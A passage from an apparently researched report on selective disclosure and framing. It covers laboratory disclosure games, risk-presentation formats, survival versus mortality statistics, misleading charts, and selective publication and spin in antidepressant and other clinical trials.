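| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
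| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The messages followed the predicted pattern, including the rise in informativeness between three and ten balls when senders could show three, although some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. But when senders had 50 balls to choose from, their messages were far more informative than the theory predicts. When they could show only one of the 50, the predicted value was close to zero and the actual value was 0.38.

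### The senders who wouldn't mislead

Across the six versions, 56% of senders showed the best balls they had in at least four rounds out of five, as the theory predicts. A smaller group showed their best balls when the urn was red, but held them back when it was yellow and often showed their worst.

Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. Senders in this game couldn't lie, because the balls they showed were real, so these people were refusing to mislead with true evidence. They made up 9% of senders who could show three balls out of ten, 17% of those who could show three out of 50, and 18% of those who had a single ball and could only show or hide it. In the three-out-of-ten version, they earned 32 points a round, while senders who selected freely earned 60.

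The exact shares depend partly on how the researchers grouped the senders. A program sorted them into three groups by how favourable their messages were in each state, and some senders fell between the selective group and the scrupulous one. The researchers got similar results with two or four groups. The label "deception-averse" is an interpretation, but it is hard to think of a selfish reason for showing a D when one has an A.

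The messages carried so much information because of these senders. An experiment on simple disclosure can't detect this sort of honesty, because in the secret-number game a scrupulous sender and a perfectly calculating one would both report everything.

### Why selection did more damage

The audience became more sceptical when the sender had more to choose from. The average guess was 82 when an A was the only ball the sender had drawn, and 64 when it was one of 50. Even 64 was too high, because an A picked from 50 was weak evidence, even allowing for the scrupulous senders.

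Farina and colleagues compared each guess with the best guess available, given what senders in that version actually did. The audience did fairly well when a sender showed everything he had. Its guesses were five points too high with one ball and not reliably different from the best guess with three. When a sender who could have shown everything showed nothing, the guesses were 10 to 15 points too high. When a sender had selected from a larger pool and filled every slot, they were 5 to 12 points too high. People therefore misjudged a single message by roughly similar amounts whether the sender had concealed evidence or selected it.

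Overall, selection misled the audience more than concealment did because it happened nearly all the time. Senders with no spare balls could only conceal, and they left just over a third of their slots empty, so the audience met concealment only in some rounds. Senders with 10 or 50 balls filled 95% to 100% of their slots, and almost every message the audience saw was selected. Averaged over all messages, guesses were five to seven points too high where senders could only conceal, and 10 to 12 points too high in three of the four versions where they could select.

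The exception was the version with three balls out of ten, where the average error was no larger than with three out of three. The researchers found an increase there only after adjusting for how favourable the messages looked. This fits the theory, because three As out of ten really are good evidence for red and leave an audience less room to be too optimistic.

A single kind of naivety could explain both errors. Farina and colleagues show that their results fit a mixture of people who reason correctly and people who take everything at face value. The second group infers nothing when something is left out, and treats a selected ball as if it had been drawn at random.

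Feedback helped less here than in the secret-number game, where it had almost eliminated the error by the end. One likely reason is that the evidence here was noisy. In the secret-number game, a guesser who assumes that a silent sender has a 3 and then sees a 1 knows he was wrong. But a guesser who trusts a worthless A will still be right about half the time, so he learns less from each round. Most real evidence is more like the urn than the secret number, and people outside the laboratory rarely find out what a sender left out.

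### What mandatory disclosure can fix

Governments usually respond to concealment by requiring disclosure. American law, for example, can require restaurants to display hygiene grades and public companies to publish financial statements. In the urn game, the equivalent rule would make senders fill all K slots.

If the sender has more evidence than he has room to report, this rule changes almost nothing, because he would fill the space anyway. A law requiring the drug company to report two trials would not have changed the leaflet.

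When the sender has no spare evidence, the rule ends concealment, but it also stops scrupulous senders from withholding a misleading A. Farina and colleagues estimate that the informativeness of messages would fall slightly as a result, from 0.46 to 0.44 with one ball and from 0.73 to 0.69 with three. The audience might still gain, because people judge evidence better when they don't have to think about what is missing. In a simulation of the one-ball game, what the audience learned stayed at 0.32 if people reacted to each message as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average reaction to each message became correct. The effect is small either way, but it would be larger in a market with fewer scrupulous sellers.

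Disclosure laws may still be useful despite these estimates. A mandatory hygiene grade, for example, gives restaurants a reason to clean their kitchens, an incentive the urn game leaves out. But such incentives can also do harm. When American hospitals and surgeons had to publish death rates for heart surgery, they began to avoid the riskiest patients, and sicker patients did worse.

A rule against selective disclosure has to change what the sender can choose from or how much he must show. Regulators could name the items he must disclose, as an employer does when she asks every applicant about the same past job. This removes his choice, but it can also leave the audience with less information. In the urn game, senders who could show three balls told the audience more when they picked from ten than when they had only three.

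Regulators could instead demand more evidence. Farina and colleagues argue that this always helps an audience with enough attention to use it, and in theory it does. Their data strongly support this when senders had ten balls. Allowing three instead of one raised what the audience learned from 0.26 to 0.62. When senders had 50 balls, the figure fell from 0.23 to 0.15, which could be due to chance but is no sign of improvement. Similarly, asking for three letters of recommendation instead of one will not help much if 50 people would write the applicant a good one.

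If readers don't have time to read more evidence, a regulator can require a standard summary of all of it, like the nutrition label on food. Somebody then has to decide what goes into the summary and check that it is accurate, so the regulator takes over part of the selection from the seller.

### When the audience doesn't know there was a choice

In all of these games, the audience knew that somebody had decided what to show. Someone scrolling through a friend's posts usually doesn't think about the articles the friend read but didn't share. They therefore infer nothing from what is missing, so unraveling can't begin.

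Ndiaye (2026), in *Who Should Know What and Why?*, tested how people use that freedom in politics. The paper, an early draft dated March 2026, reports the first of two planned experiments. In the summer of 2025, 1,200 American adults learned the correct answers to four factual questions about immigration. Two answers tend to favour immigration: immigrants have a lower crime rate than people born in the United States and are more likely to be in the labour force. The other two tend to count against it: unauthorised border crossings had been higher in the previous five years than the historical average, and first-generation immigrants have higher net fiscal costs at the state and local level.

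Each participant also divided $500 between a group that campaigns for more immigration and one that campaigns for less, knowing that one participant's choice would be carried out. This revealed their politics more reliably than a survey question would. They then decided, for each fact, whether to pass it on to a person who had got it wrong or didn't know it. The recipients didn't know that anyone was making this decision. For half of the participants, the recipient would later divide $500 in the same way.

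People shared most of the facts, including those that didn't suit their politics. Among those who got no extra information about how persuasive such facts are, 93% shared a fact that suited their politics and 87% shared one that didn't. When the recipient was about to decide about a donation, the figures were 95% and 82%. The gap roughly doubled, from 7 percentage points to 13, mostly because people held back more of the facts that didn't suit their politics.

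The basic gap appeared in every condition, so it looks solid, but the doubling is less certain. Among another 600 participants, who had first read about a study in which facts about immigration strongly affected attitudes, the prospect of a donation widened the gap only from 7.5 points to 9.6. The increase is still statistically significant in Ndiaye's main analysis, which combines all the participants. Mentioning the donation may also have widened the gap by making people think about politics, regardless of what they hoped the recipient would do.

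A gap of seven points grows as information passes from person to person, because each one filters what the last one shared. If a fact had to pass through five like-minded people in a row, each sharing at the rates in the first condition, a welcome fact would reach the end 71% of the time and an unwelcome one 48% of the time. This is only an illustration, since real people don't pass facts along in chains of five. The experiment may understate selectivity, because participants could share all four facts with no effort, while a person who posts one article a day out of the dozens she reads has to leave most of them out.

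### Do competing senders cure the problem?

If one side leaves something out, the other side can supply it. Courts and defenders of a free press rely on this idea. Milgrom and John Roberts examined it in a 1986 paper, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They found that competition between senders may be unnecessary if the audience is sophisticated and well informed, because unraveling already brings out the facts. If the audience is naive, competition in general isn't enough. But if the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for some or all of what the audience lacks, because each sender wants to reveal what the other wants to hide.

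Much competition doesn't meet that condition. Two restaurants compete for customers, but neither has the other's hygiene certificate, so each can still hide its own bad grade. In one experiment that Jin and colleagues describe, job applicants competed by disclosing information about themselves to an employer played by a computer, which couldn't be naive. Farina and Leccese report that some applicants still held information back. They also list an experiment by Jesal Sheth, in which the audience compared two competing senders and chose between them, among the studies where unraveling stayed incomplete.

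Opposed senders with access to the same facts inform readers better, though selection limits how much they can achieve. Penczynski, Koch and Zhang have run laboratory experiments on competition between senders who can pick their evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time. One sender shows up to three heads from ten tosses, and his opponent shows up to three tails. If the coin is fair, both can usually show three. A reader who takes those six tosses at face value puts the chance of a biased coin at 21%, close to the 27% that a careful reader would reach, so the opponent has undone nearly all of the harm from the first sender's selection.

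But if the coin is biased, the opponent may find only two tails. A reader who takes the tosses at face value sees three heads and two tails, and puts the chance that the coin is biased at 40%. A careful reader notices that the opponent would have shown a third tail if he had one, and puts the chance at 87%. Competition protects the naive reader from a one-sided case, but it can also make lopsided evidence look balanced, as the fair-minded journalist did in the tobacco model.

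The drug company's competitors would want to tell the public about the three failed trials, but they can do so only if they know the trials took place.

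## How do metrics, context and wording change what the same evidence seems to show?

A reader who knew the results of all five drug trials could still think well or badly of the drug, depending on how someone described the results. Researchers use "framing" to mean two things. One is replacing a description with a logically equivalent one, such as calling a glass half full instead of half empty. The other is emphasising some facts over others, so that two accurate descriptions don't contain quite the same information.

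### Equivalent descriptions

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths.

| Wording | The certain programme | The gamble | Chose the certain programme |
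|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Yet most students preferred the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

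Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved adds a little less value, so saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and people take the certain 200. Each further death also feels a little less bad than the one before, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and people gamble. The wording matters because it determines whether people start counting from nobody saved or from nobody dead.

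Later research has replicated the effect, though at a smaller size. In 2014 the Many Labs project gave the problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original.

Researchers also dispute whether the two wordings are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme better in the first wording than in the second. When he added the word "exactly", the effect disappeared. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson added the same word in their own tests and still found a large effect, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

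Health claims are often open to this kind of framing. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people judged an imaginary vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People found it less attractive when told that it worked in half of all cases than when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally common strains.

### Emphasis

In 1993, the communication researcher Robert Entman defined framing more broadly, as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it.

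Entman had earlier compared American news coverage of two disasters. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, and in 1988 a US Navy ship shot down an Iranian one and killed 290. Journalists covered the first mainly as a moral outrage and the second mainly as a technical failure. The two events differed in ways that could justify some of the contrast. Critics of this kind of framing often face this difficulty, because to show that an emphasis is slanted they need a view of what the right emphasis would have been.

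Selective emphasis in a news story is also harder for a reader to undo, because she needs facts that the story played down or left out. Turning "200 saved" into "400 die" takes only subtraction, even if few people bother to do it.

The leaflet's "halved" is an example of the second kind of framing, though it may look like the first, because a reader can't turn it into "from two in 100 to one in 100" without knowing the starting risk.

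### The leaflet's arithmetic

The table below gives the drug company's results in three measures. An absolute change is the difference between the old risk and the new one, and a relative change is that difference as a proportion of the old risk. The number needed to treat is how many patients must take the drug for one of them to benefit.

| | Heart attacks, two favourable trials | Heart attacks, all five trials | Serious bleeding, all five trials |
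|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 2 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| With the drug | 1 in 100 | 1.6 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Relative change | 50% lower | 20% lower | 100% higher |
| Absolute change | 1 percentage point lower | 0.4 points lower | 1 point higher |
| Patients treated | 100 per heart attack prevented | 250 per heart attack prevented | 100 per extra bleed |

If 1,000 heart-attack survivors took the drug, it would prevent four heart attacks and cause ten serious bleeds.

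Suppose a regulator then makes the company use all five trials and mention bleeding. The company could print, "Cuts heart attacks by 20%. Serious bleeding rises by only one percentage point." Both sentences are correct, but the first uses the relative change and the second the absolute one, so a reader compares 20 with 1 and thinks the benefit is much larger than the harm. If both used the same measure, she would compare 20% with 100%, or 0.4 points with 1, and either way see that the harm was larger.

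The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has campaigned against this practice, known as mismatched framing. Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing* cites a study of three leading medical journals, the *BMJ*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, which found it in a third of the articles from 2004 to 2006 that reported both benefits and harms. The mismatch doesn't always favour treatment. *Systematic evaluation of written health information on PSA based screening in Germany* covers 14 leaflets and booklets about a blood test for prostate cancer. Two gave figures only for the benefits, and another two only for the harms.

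Drug advertisers often omit absolute figures. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* includes a Canadian study of 130 advertisements. None gave an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat, and only nine gave the data a doctor would need to calculate them.

### How much the format changes people's judgement

*Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* reports an experiment that used almost the same numbers as the leaflet. General practitioners were asked to imagine being a 55-year-old woman who could take medication against heart disease. When told the drug would reduce her risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50%, 68% said they would take it. When told it would raise her chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% did. The second wording isn't neutral either, because it makes a halved risk look like almost nothing.

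Cochrane's 2011 review *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* combined 35 studies of how the choice of format affects people. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations, so the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three-quarters of those who saw the absolute one. People also thought the relative reductions were larger, but that estimate is much less certain. They understood the two formats about equally well. The number needed to treat was a poor remedy because people understood it less well than either.

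Cochrane found no overall difference between health professionals and the public. A later survey in Geneva suggests the same. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that about 800 doctors and 730 patients in the survey judged an imaginary new drug. Some read that 96% of patients survived with the new drug and 94% with the old one, some that 4% died rather than 6%, some that the new drug cut deaths by a third, and some read all three. The wording swayed doctors about as much as patients.

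These studies measured opinions and hypothetical choices. None of the comparisons in the Cochrane review measured what people went on to do, so the effect on real prescriptions and patients could be smaller.

A British scare suggests that the effect can also be large. In 1995 the country's drug safety committee warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and one estimate attributed 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year to the scare. Nobody can be sure how many of those women would have kept taking it if they had heard the absolute figure, but the case shows that relative numbers can exaggerate a harm as easily as a benefit.

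### What relative figures are good for

Relative figures have a proper use. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, the plan for a study of how reviewers report risk, notes that relative effects tend to be more consistent than absolute ones. A doctor can therefore often apply the relative effect from a trial to a patient whose starting risk differs from that of the trial's participants.

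This is also why it mattered that the company left out who its patients were. Suppose a healthy person's risk of a heart attack is 2 in 1,000, a tenth of the risk in the trials, and that the drug lowers it by the same 20%. It would then prevent one heart attack for every 2,500 healthy people who took it. If bleeding is as common among them as it was in the trials, those 2,500 people would also suffer 25 extra serious bleeds. "Cuts heart attacks by 20%" would be true of both groups, but healthy people would have 25 extra bleeds for each heart attack prevented, compared with two and a half among the survivors in the trials.

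Printing the starting risk next to the relative change helps readers do this sum, but not all of them will manage it. Bodemer, Meder and Gigerenzer (2014), in *Communicating Relative Risk Changes with Baseline Risk*, found that success depends on how the starting risk is presented and how good the reader is with numbers. Readers don't need to do the sum if they are given the number of events per 1,000 people with and without the drug.

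### Survival and mortality

In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, was running for president after recovering from prostate cancer. He said in an advertisement that his chance of surviving the disease was 82% in the United States but would have been only 44% in England, under "socialized medicine". Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013), in *Five year survival rates can mislead*, point out that men in the two countries were about equally likely to die of it.

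Giuliani used five-year survival rates, the share of diagnosed patients who are still alive five years later. Mortality is the share of the whole population that dies of the disease. Survival can rise without mortality falling, for two reasons.

In a hypothetical town, 100 people a year develop a dangerous cancer. Doctors diagnose them from symptoms at age 66 and cure 40. The other 60 die at 69. The town then starts screening, which finds the cancer at 63 in 30 of the people who will die. Treatment doesn't help these 30, and they still die at 69, but they now count as five-year survivors because they die six years after diagnosis. This is called lead-time bias. The screening also finds 100 tiny cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis.

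| | Patients diagnosed | Alive five years later | Five-year survival | Die of the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| Screening finds 30 fatal cancers earlier | 100 | 70 | 70% | 60 |
| It also finds 100 harmless cancers | 200 | 170 | 85% | 60 |

The survival rate has more than doubled, although nobody has lived longer. Some people are worse off because they were treated for a disease that would never have troubled them.

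Survival rates often mislead doctors about whether screening works. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth describe a study of 65 German specialists in internal medicine, in which 5% thought screening effective when they saw its benefit as mortality rates and 78% did when they saw it as survival rates. The 65 weren't a random sample, but in a random sample of 412 American primary care doctors, 76% thought that better survival among people whose cancer was found by screening proved that screening saves lives.

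*Deceptive measures of progress in the NHS long-term plan for cancer* (Oke, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme real case. After South Korean clinics began offering thyroid ultrasound checks, the recorded rate of thyroid cancer rose fifteenfold within a decade. The entire increase was in small tumours that hardly ever kill anyone. A medical tourism website then advertised the world's highest survival rate for thyroid cancer.

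Oke and colleagues attribute the problem to the denominator. Survival is a share of diagnosed cases, so looking harder for cancer changes the denominator. The share of cancers found at an early stage has the same flaw. After American doctors introduced mammography in the 1980s, that share rose from 55% to 75% for breast cancer, although the number of women first diagnosed at a late stage stayed about the same. For every 45 late-stage cancers, doctors found 55 early ones before the change and 135 after it.

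However, Oke and colleagues call survival a perfectly valid measure in a randomised trial of a treatment, where patients in both groups are diagnosed the same way. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth cite a finding that changes in survival over fifty years did not correlate with changes in mortality for the 20 most common solid tumours. Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, reply that mortality also depends on how many people get cancer, which can hide the effect of better treatment. They compare survival with deaths per diagnosed case instead and find a connection.

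That is a fair point about treatment, but their measure also has a weakness. In the imaginary town, screening that finds the harmless cancers lowers deaths per diagnosed case from 60 in 100 to 60 in 200, so the measure would improve even though the same people die.

In February 2026, the UK government chose survival rather than mortality as the measure for its cancer target in England. Its announcement, *Three in four cancer patients to survive long term under new plan*, promised that 75% of people diagnosed from 2035 would be "cancer-free or living well" after five years, up from the 60% who now survive that long, and said this would mean 320,000 more lives saved. According to the government's *Technical annex to the 2026 National Cancer Plan* (2026), survival shows more clearly how well the health service diagnoses and treats people with cancer, because mortality partly reflects how many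 people get it.

The reason is sound, but it doesn't justify claims about lives saved. The plan relies heavily on earlier diagnosis, which raises survival rates whether or not it postpones anyone's death. A comment from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) includes measurable reductions in mortality in its central test of the plan. Cancer Research UK's *Unlocking the power of earlier cancer diagnosis* (2025) had proposed a target based on the rate of late-stage diagnoses, while acknowledging that this is a more complex measure.

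Even that rate can mislead. Oke and colleagues mention a British trial of ovarian cancer screening that reduced the most advanced cases by 25% without reducing deaths. They also note that trials of screening for lung, colon and prostate cancer found fewer deaths from the targeted cancer but no fewer deaths overall. This could be chance, because one cancer causes only a small part of all deaths and a trial would need hundreds of thousands of people to detect the difference. But people who hear that screening "saves lives" probably expect it to help them live longer, which those trials don't establish.

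### Start dates, denominators, subgroups and axes

The choice of start date can change how large a trend appears. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, and for years afterwards people who doubted global warming often measured from it. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the trend for 1998 to 2012 as 0.05°C per decade. For the 15-year periods starting in 1995 and 1996, it was 0.13°C and 0.14°C per decade. Moving the period back by two years nearly tripled the rate of warming in the same temperature record. The simplest check is to see whether the trend changes when the period begins a little earlier or later.

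The choice of denominator also matters outside cancer statistics. Flying is far safer than driving per kilometre travelled, but it compares much less favourably per journey, because flights are long and most crashes happen near take-off or landing. A passenger choosing how to cross a continent needs the per-kilometre figure, but someone judging the risk of boarding a flight might reasonably want the per-journey one.

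Subgroups give a sender more results to choose from. If a drug does nothing and its maker looks at 20 separate groups of patients, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to benefit. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, illustrated the problem by grouping patients by star sign. Aspirin clearly saved lives overall, but patients born under Gemini or Libra appeared to do slightly worse on it.

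Combining groups can mislead too. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women, which looked like discrimination. Within most departments, women did about as well as men or better, but they were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. The figures by department gave a better picture here, so a rule such as "always report the total" would not have helped. A sender has to justify the way the data are split, preferably by choosing the split before seeing the results.

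A chart can mislead while showing every number correctly. Over the five trials, 98.0% of patients without the drug avoided a heart attack, compared with 98.4% of those with it. If the company drew this as a bar chart with an axis starting at 97.8%, the second bar would be three times as tall as the first. Brenda Yang and colleagues found in 2021 that shortened axes made differences look bigger even to people who had just read a warning about them, though the warning reduced the effect somewhat.

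A chart can also mislead by using too wide a scale. In 2015 the magazine *National Review* published a chart of global temperature on a scale from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, which made more than a century of warming look like an almost flat line. Bars should start at zero because readers compare their lengths, but lines need not. A line chart's scale should make changes that matter visible, and people who disagree about what matters will draw different charts.

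### Quotation out of context

A quotation can be accurate and still misrepresent its author. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin wrote that the idea of natural selection forming the eye seemed "absurd in the highest possible degree". Opponents of evolution have quoted the remark ever since as a confession. But Darwin raised the objection in order to answer it, and he went straight on to explain how the eye could have developed through many small steps, each useful to the animal that had it.

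The method works because readers assume that a quotation represents its author's argument, much as the car buyer assumed that the seller was answering his question. Suppose a doctor wrote of the drug, "The first two trials looked promising, but the next three found no benefit." The company could print "promising" on its leaflet above her name. She did use the word, so a reader would have to find the original to discover that she had concluded the opposite.

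Every quotation leaves out most of its source, so its length is a poor guide to whether it is fair. A better test is whether the author would accept the quoted words as a statement of her view. Readers can check this by reading the sentences on either side or by asking her.

### Vague words, order and buried caveats

With a phrase as vague as "generally well tolerated", each reader supplies her own idea of how many bleeds it allows.

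Vague words don't always reassure people, though, and can make a risk seem larger than a number would. European guidelines define a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients. In 2004 Peter Knapp and colleagues told some heart patients that constipation was a common side effect of their medicine, and told others that it affected 2.5% of people. On average, the first group put their own chance of getting constipated at about 34%, and the second at about 8%.

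Some word substitutions change the claim itself. Gigerenzer's *Full disclosure about cancer screening* gives the example of calling early detection "prevention", which wrongly suggests that screening lowers the odds of getting cancer.

The order of information also matters. In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch read people a list of six adjectives describing someone, from "intelligent" to "envious", and read others the same list backwards. Those who heard the good traits first formed a better impression of the person. A leaflet that begins with the benefit may make a treatment look better in the same way, though a result from a list of adjectives may not apply to medical decisions.

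The position of a caveat also affects whether anybody reads it. The company could print the bleeding figures in small type on the back of its leaflet and say, correctly, that it had disclosed them. Researchers can similarly leave a disappointing main result out of a paper's summary. Since 2024, American regulators have required broadcast drug advertisements to state the main risks in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner, without sounds or images that make the statement harder to follow. Such rules treat a fact as disclosed only if the audience is likely to take it in, which seems the right standard for a leaflet too.

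### The reply that frames carry information

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that people who respond to wording often aren't making a mistake, because logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. They make this argument in several papers and in a book chapter, *Framing effects and rationality*.

People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before and half full if it was empty before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from the glass, although that isn't part of the phrase's literal meaning. Suppose speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time when the glass had been full and 30% of the time when it had been empty. The likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so a listener who started with even odds should now be 70% confident that the glass had been full.

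Similarly, a doctor who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting that this is a good result compared with the alternatives. A patient who takes the hint isn't being foolish. Philosophers disagree about whether such hints are part of what the words mean or are inferred by listeners from how the words are used, a question that *Meaning and framing* (Fisher, 2020) explores.

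The argument is persuasive for conversations between people who want to inform each other. It also explains why framing works so well on sensible audiences, who have learned from honest speakers what a choice of words usually indicates. But wording is informative only if the speaker's choice of words depends on the facts. If a salesman would say "half full" whatever had happened to the glass, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing from his choice of words. A listener who doesn't know this will still draw the usual inference, and the salesman can rely on that. Sher and McKenzie's reply therefore defends the audience's response to framing but doesn't excuse a sender who exploits it.

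The reply also does not cover every case in which wording changes people's minds. The doctors in Geneva who read survival rates had the figures for both drugs, so they had little need for a hint about which was better. And the reply concerns equivalent descriptions, whereas "halved" gives a reader less information than "from two in 100 to one in 100". A reader impressed by "halved" may have reasoned sensibly from a guess that the risk was high. Care with the wording could not have corrected that guess, because the company never printed the actual risk.

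## How often does science report selectively, and what does it do to readers?

Readers of the invented leaflet could not find out how many trials the company had run, but for real medicines, regulators usually know. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse them, and later hand over the raw data. Researchers can therefore compare the FDA's files with the articles that doctors read. Most sciences have no such record, so the best measurements of selective reporting come from medicine.

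### The antidepressant files

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The files held 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers noted whether the FDA thought the drug had succeeded on its primary outcome, the measure the company had chosen beforehand to decide the trial.

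The researchers then looked for an article on the same drug with the same doses, trial length, number of patients and lead investigator. If they found none in databases or reference lists, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter with a deadline. Few articles named a primary outcome, so they treated the first result in each article as its primary one.

| The FDA's verdict | Trials | Article reported success | Article reported no success | No article found |
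|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |

"Questionable" covers trials that were neither positive nor clearly negative, such as those that failed on the primary outcome but did well on several others. A doctor who tracked down all 51 articles would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA counted 38 successes among the 74 trials, or 51%.

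The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's effect as the difference between patients on the drug and patients on placebo, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41, or 32% higher, in the journals. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%.

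Most of that inflation seems to come from the missing trials. By the FDA's figures, published trials had an average effect of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way articles reported the remaining trials raised it further, to 0.41. Eleven articles presented a trial that hadn't succeeded as a success. Nine left out the disappointing primary result, and two reported it less prominently than a more favorable one.

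Each of the 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers combined all its trials. The researchers also ignored articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in those articles. Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case, since similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs showed less of the same bias.

### What improved

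Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 30 trials, 15 were positive, and all of these appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, seven appeared as negative. That is 47%, against 11% for the older drugs. (The 11% is four trials in 37, where the 2008 paper had three in 36.)

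The average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals. The inflation halved in absolute terms, from 0.10 to 0.05, but in relative terms it fell only from 32% to about 21%, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect in the FDA's data. It disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but those tend to be the doses that did best, so there were fewer unfavorable results to hide.

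The improvement was uneven across drugs. Five of the six trials never published in a journal tested one drug, vilazodone, while every trial of the two newest drugs was published with the result the FDA had recorded. With so few drugs, a couple of companies' decisions could account for much of the change.

Meanwhile, leading journals had begun to require companies to register trials publicly in advance, and a 2007 law had made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these rules probably played a major part in making companies more open. But they concede that companies might have become more open without them, because antidepressants had also attracted lawsuits and a good deal of bad publicity.

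### Spin

The 11 articles that presented failures as successes are examples of spin, which is reporting that makes a study's results look more favourable than they are. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Boutron, Dutton and colleagues made the first systematic count of spin. They selected 72 of 616 reports of randomised trials from December 2006. Each of the 72 had a clear primary outcome and a nonsignificant result on it, meaning that chance could easily explain the difference between the treatments. Two readers then checked whether each article still presented the treatment as beneficial or distracted from the disappointing result.

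Spin appeared in 18% of the titles, in the results section of 38% of the abstracts, and in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts. In nearly a quarter of the abstracts, the conclusions dealt only with how well the treatment worked. Spin was slightly less common in the conclusions of the articles themselves, at 50%. The difference is unfortunate because many doctors read only the abstract.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints one example, an abstract about breast cancer, with the treatments' names removed. The trial gave 400 women either treatment A or treatment B and measured how long it took for the cancer to progress. The result was compatible with A slowing progression by about a quarter or speeding it up by 14%. The abstract concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. The abstract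 also stressed that responses to A lasted longer and left out the death rates, which were 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B.

Stressing the one good result in an abstract is selective emphasis, which can mislead even if every number is correct. The claim "at least as effective" is unjustified because the evidence doesn't support it. A count of spin includes both kinds of statement.

### How common is it?

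Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, gathered 35 studies of spin. In samples of trials with nonsignificant primary results, the typical share of abstracts with spin was about 60%, close to the figure from 2010. Across all kinds of trials and all parts of the article, the share ranged from about 10% to 100%. The 100% figure came from only ten trials of implantable heart defibrillators, and nine of the ten articles did not discuss complications.

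The forms of spin also depend on the kind of study. Researchers who only observe patients usually can't establish that a treatment caused an outcome, so spin in these studies often means making causal claims such as "X increases Y". In wound care trials, researchers selected favourable results for the abstract. Of 43 trials that named no primary outcome, 74% reported at least one nonsignificant result in the main text, but only 28% did so in the abstract.

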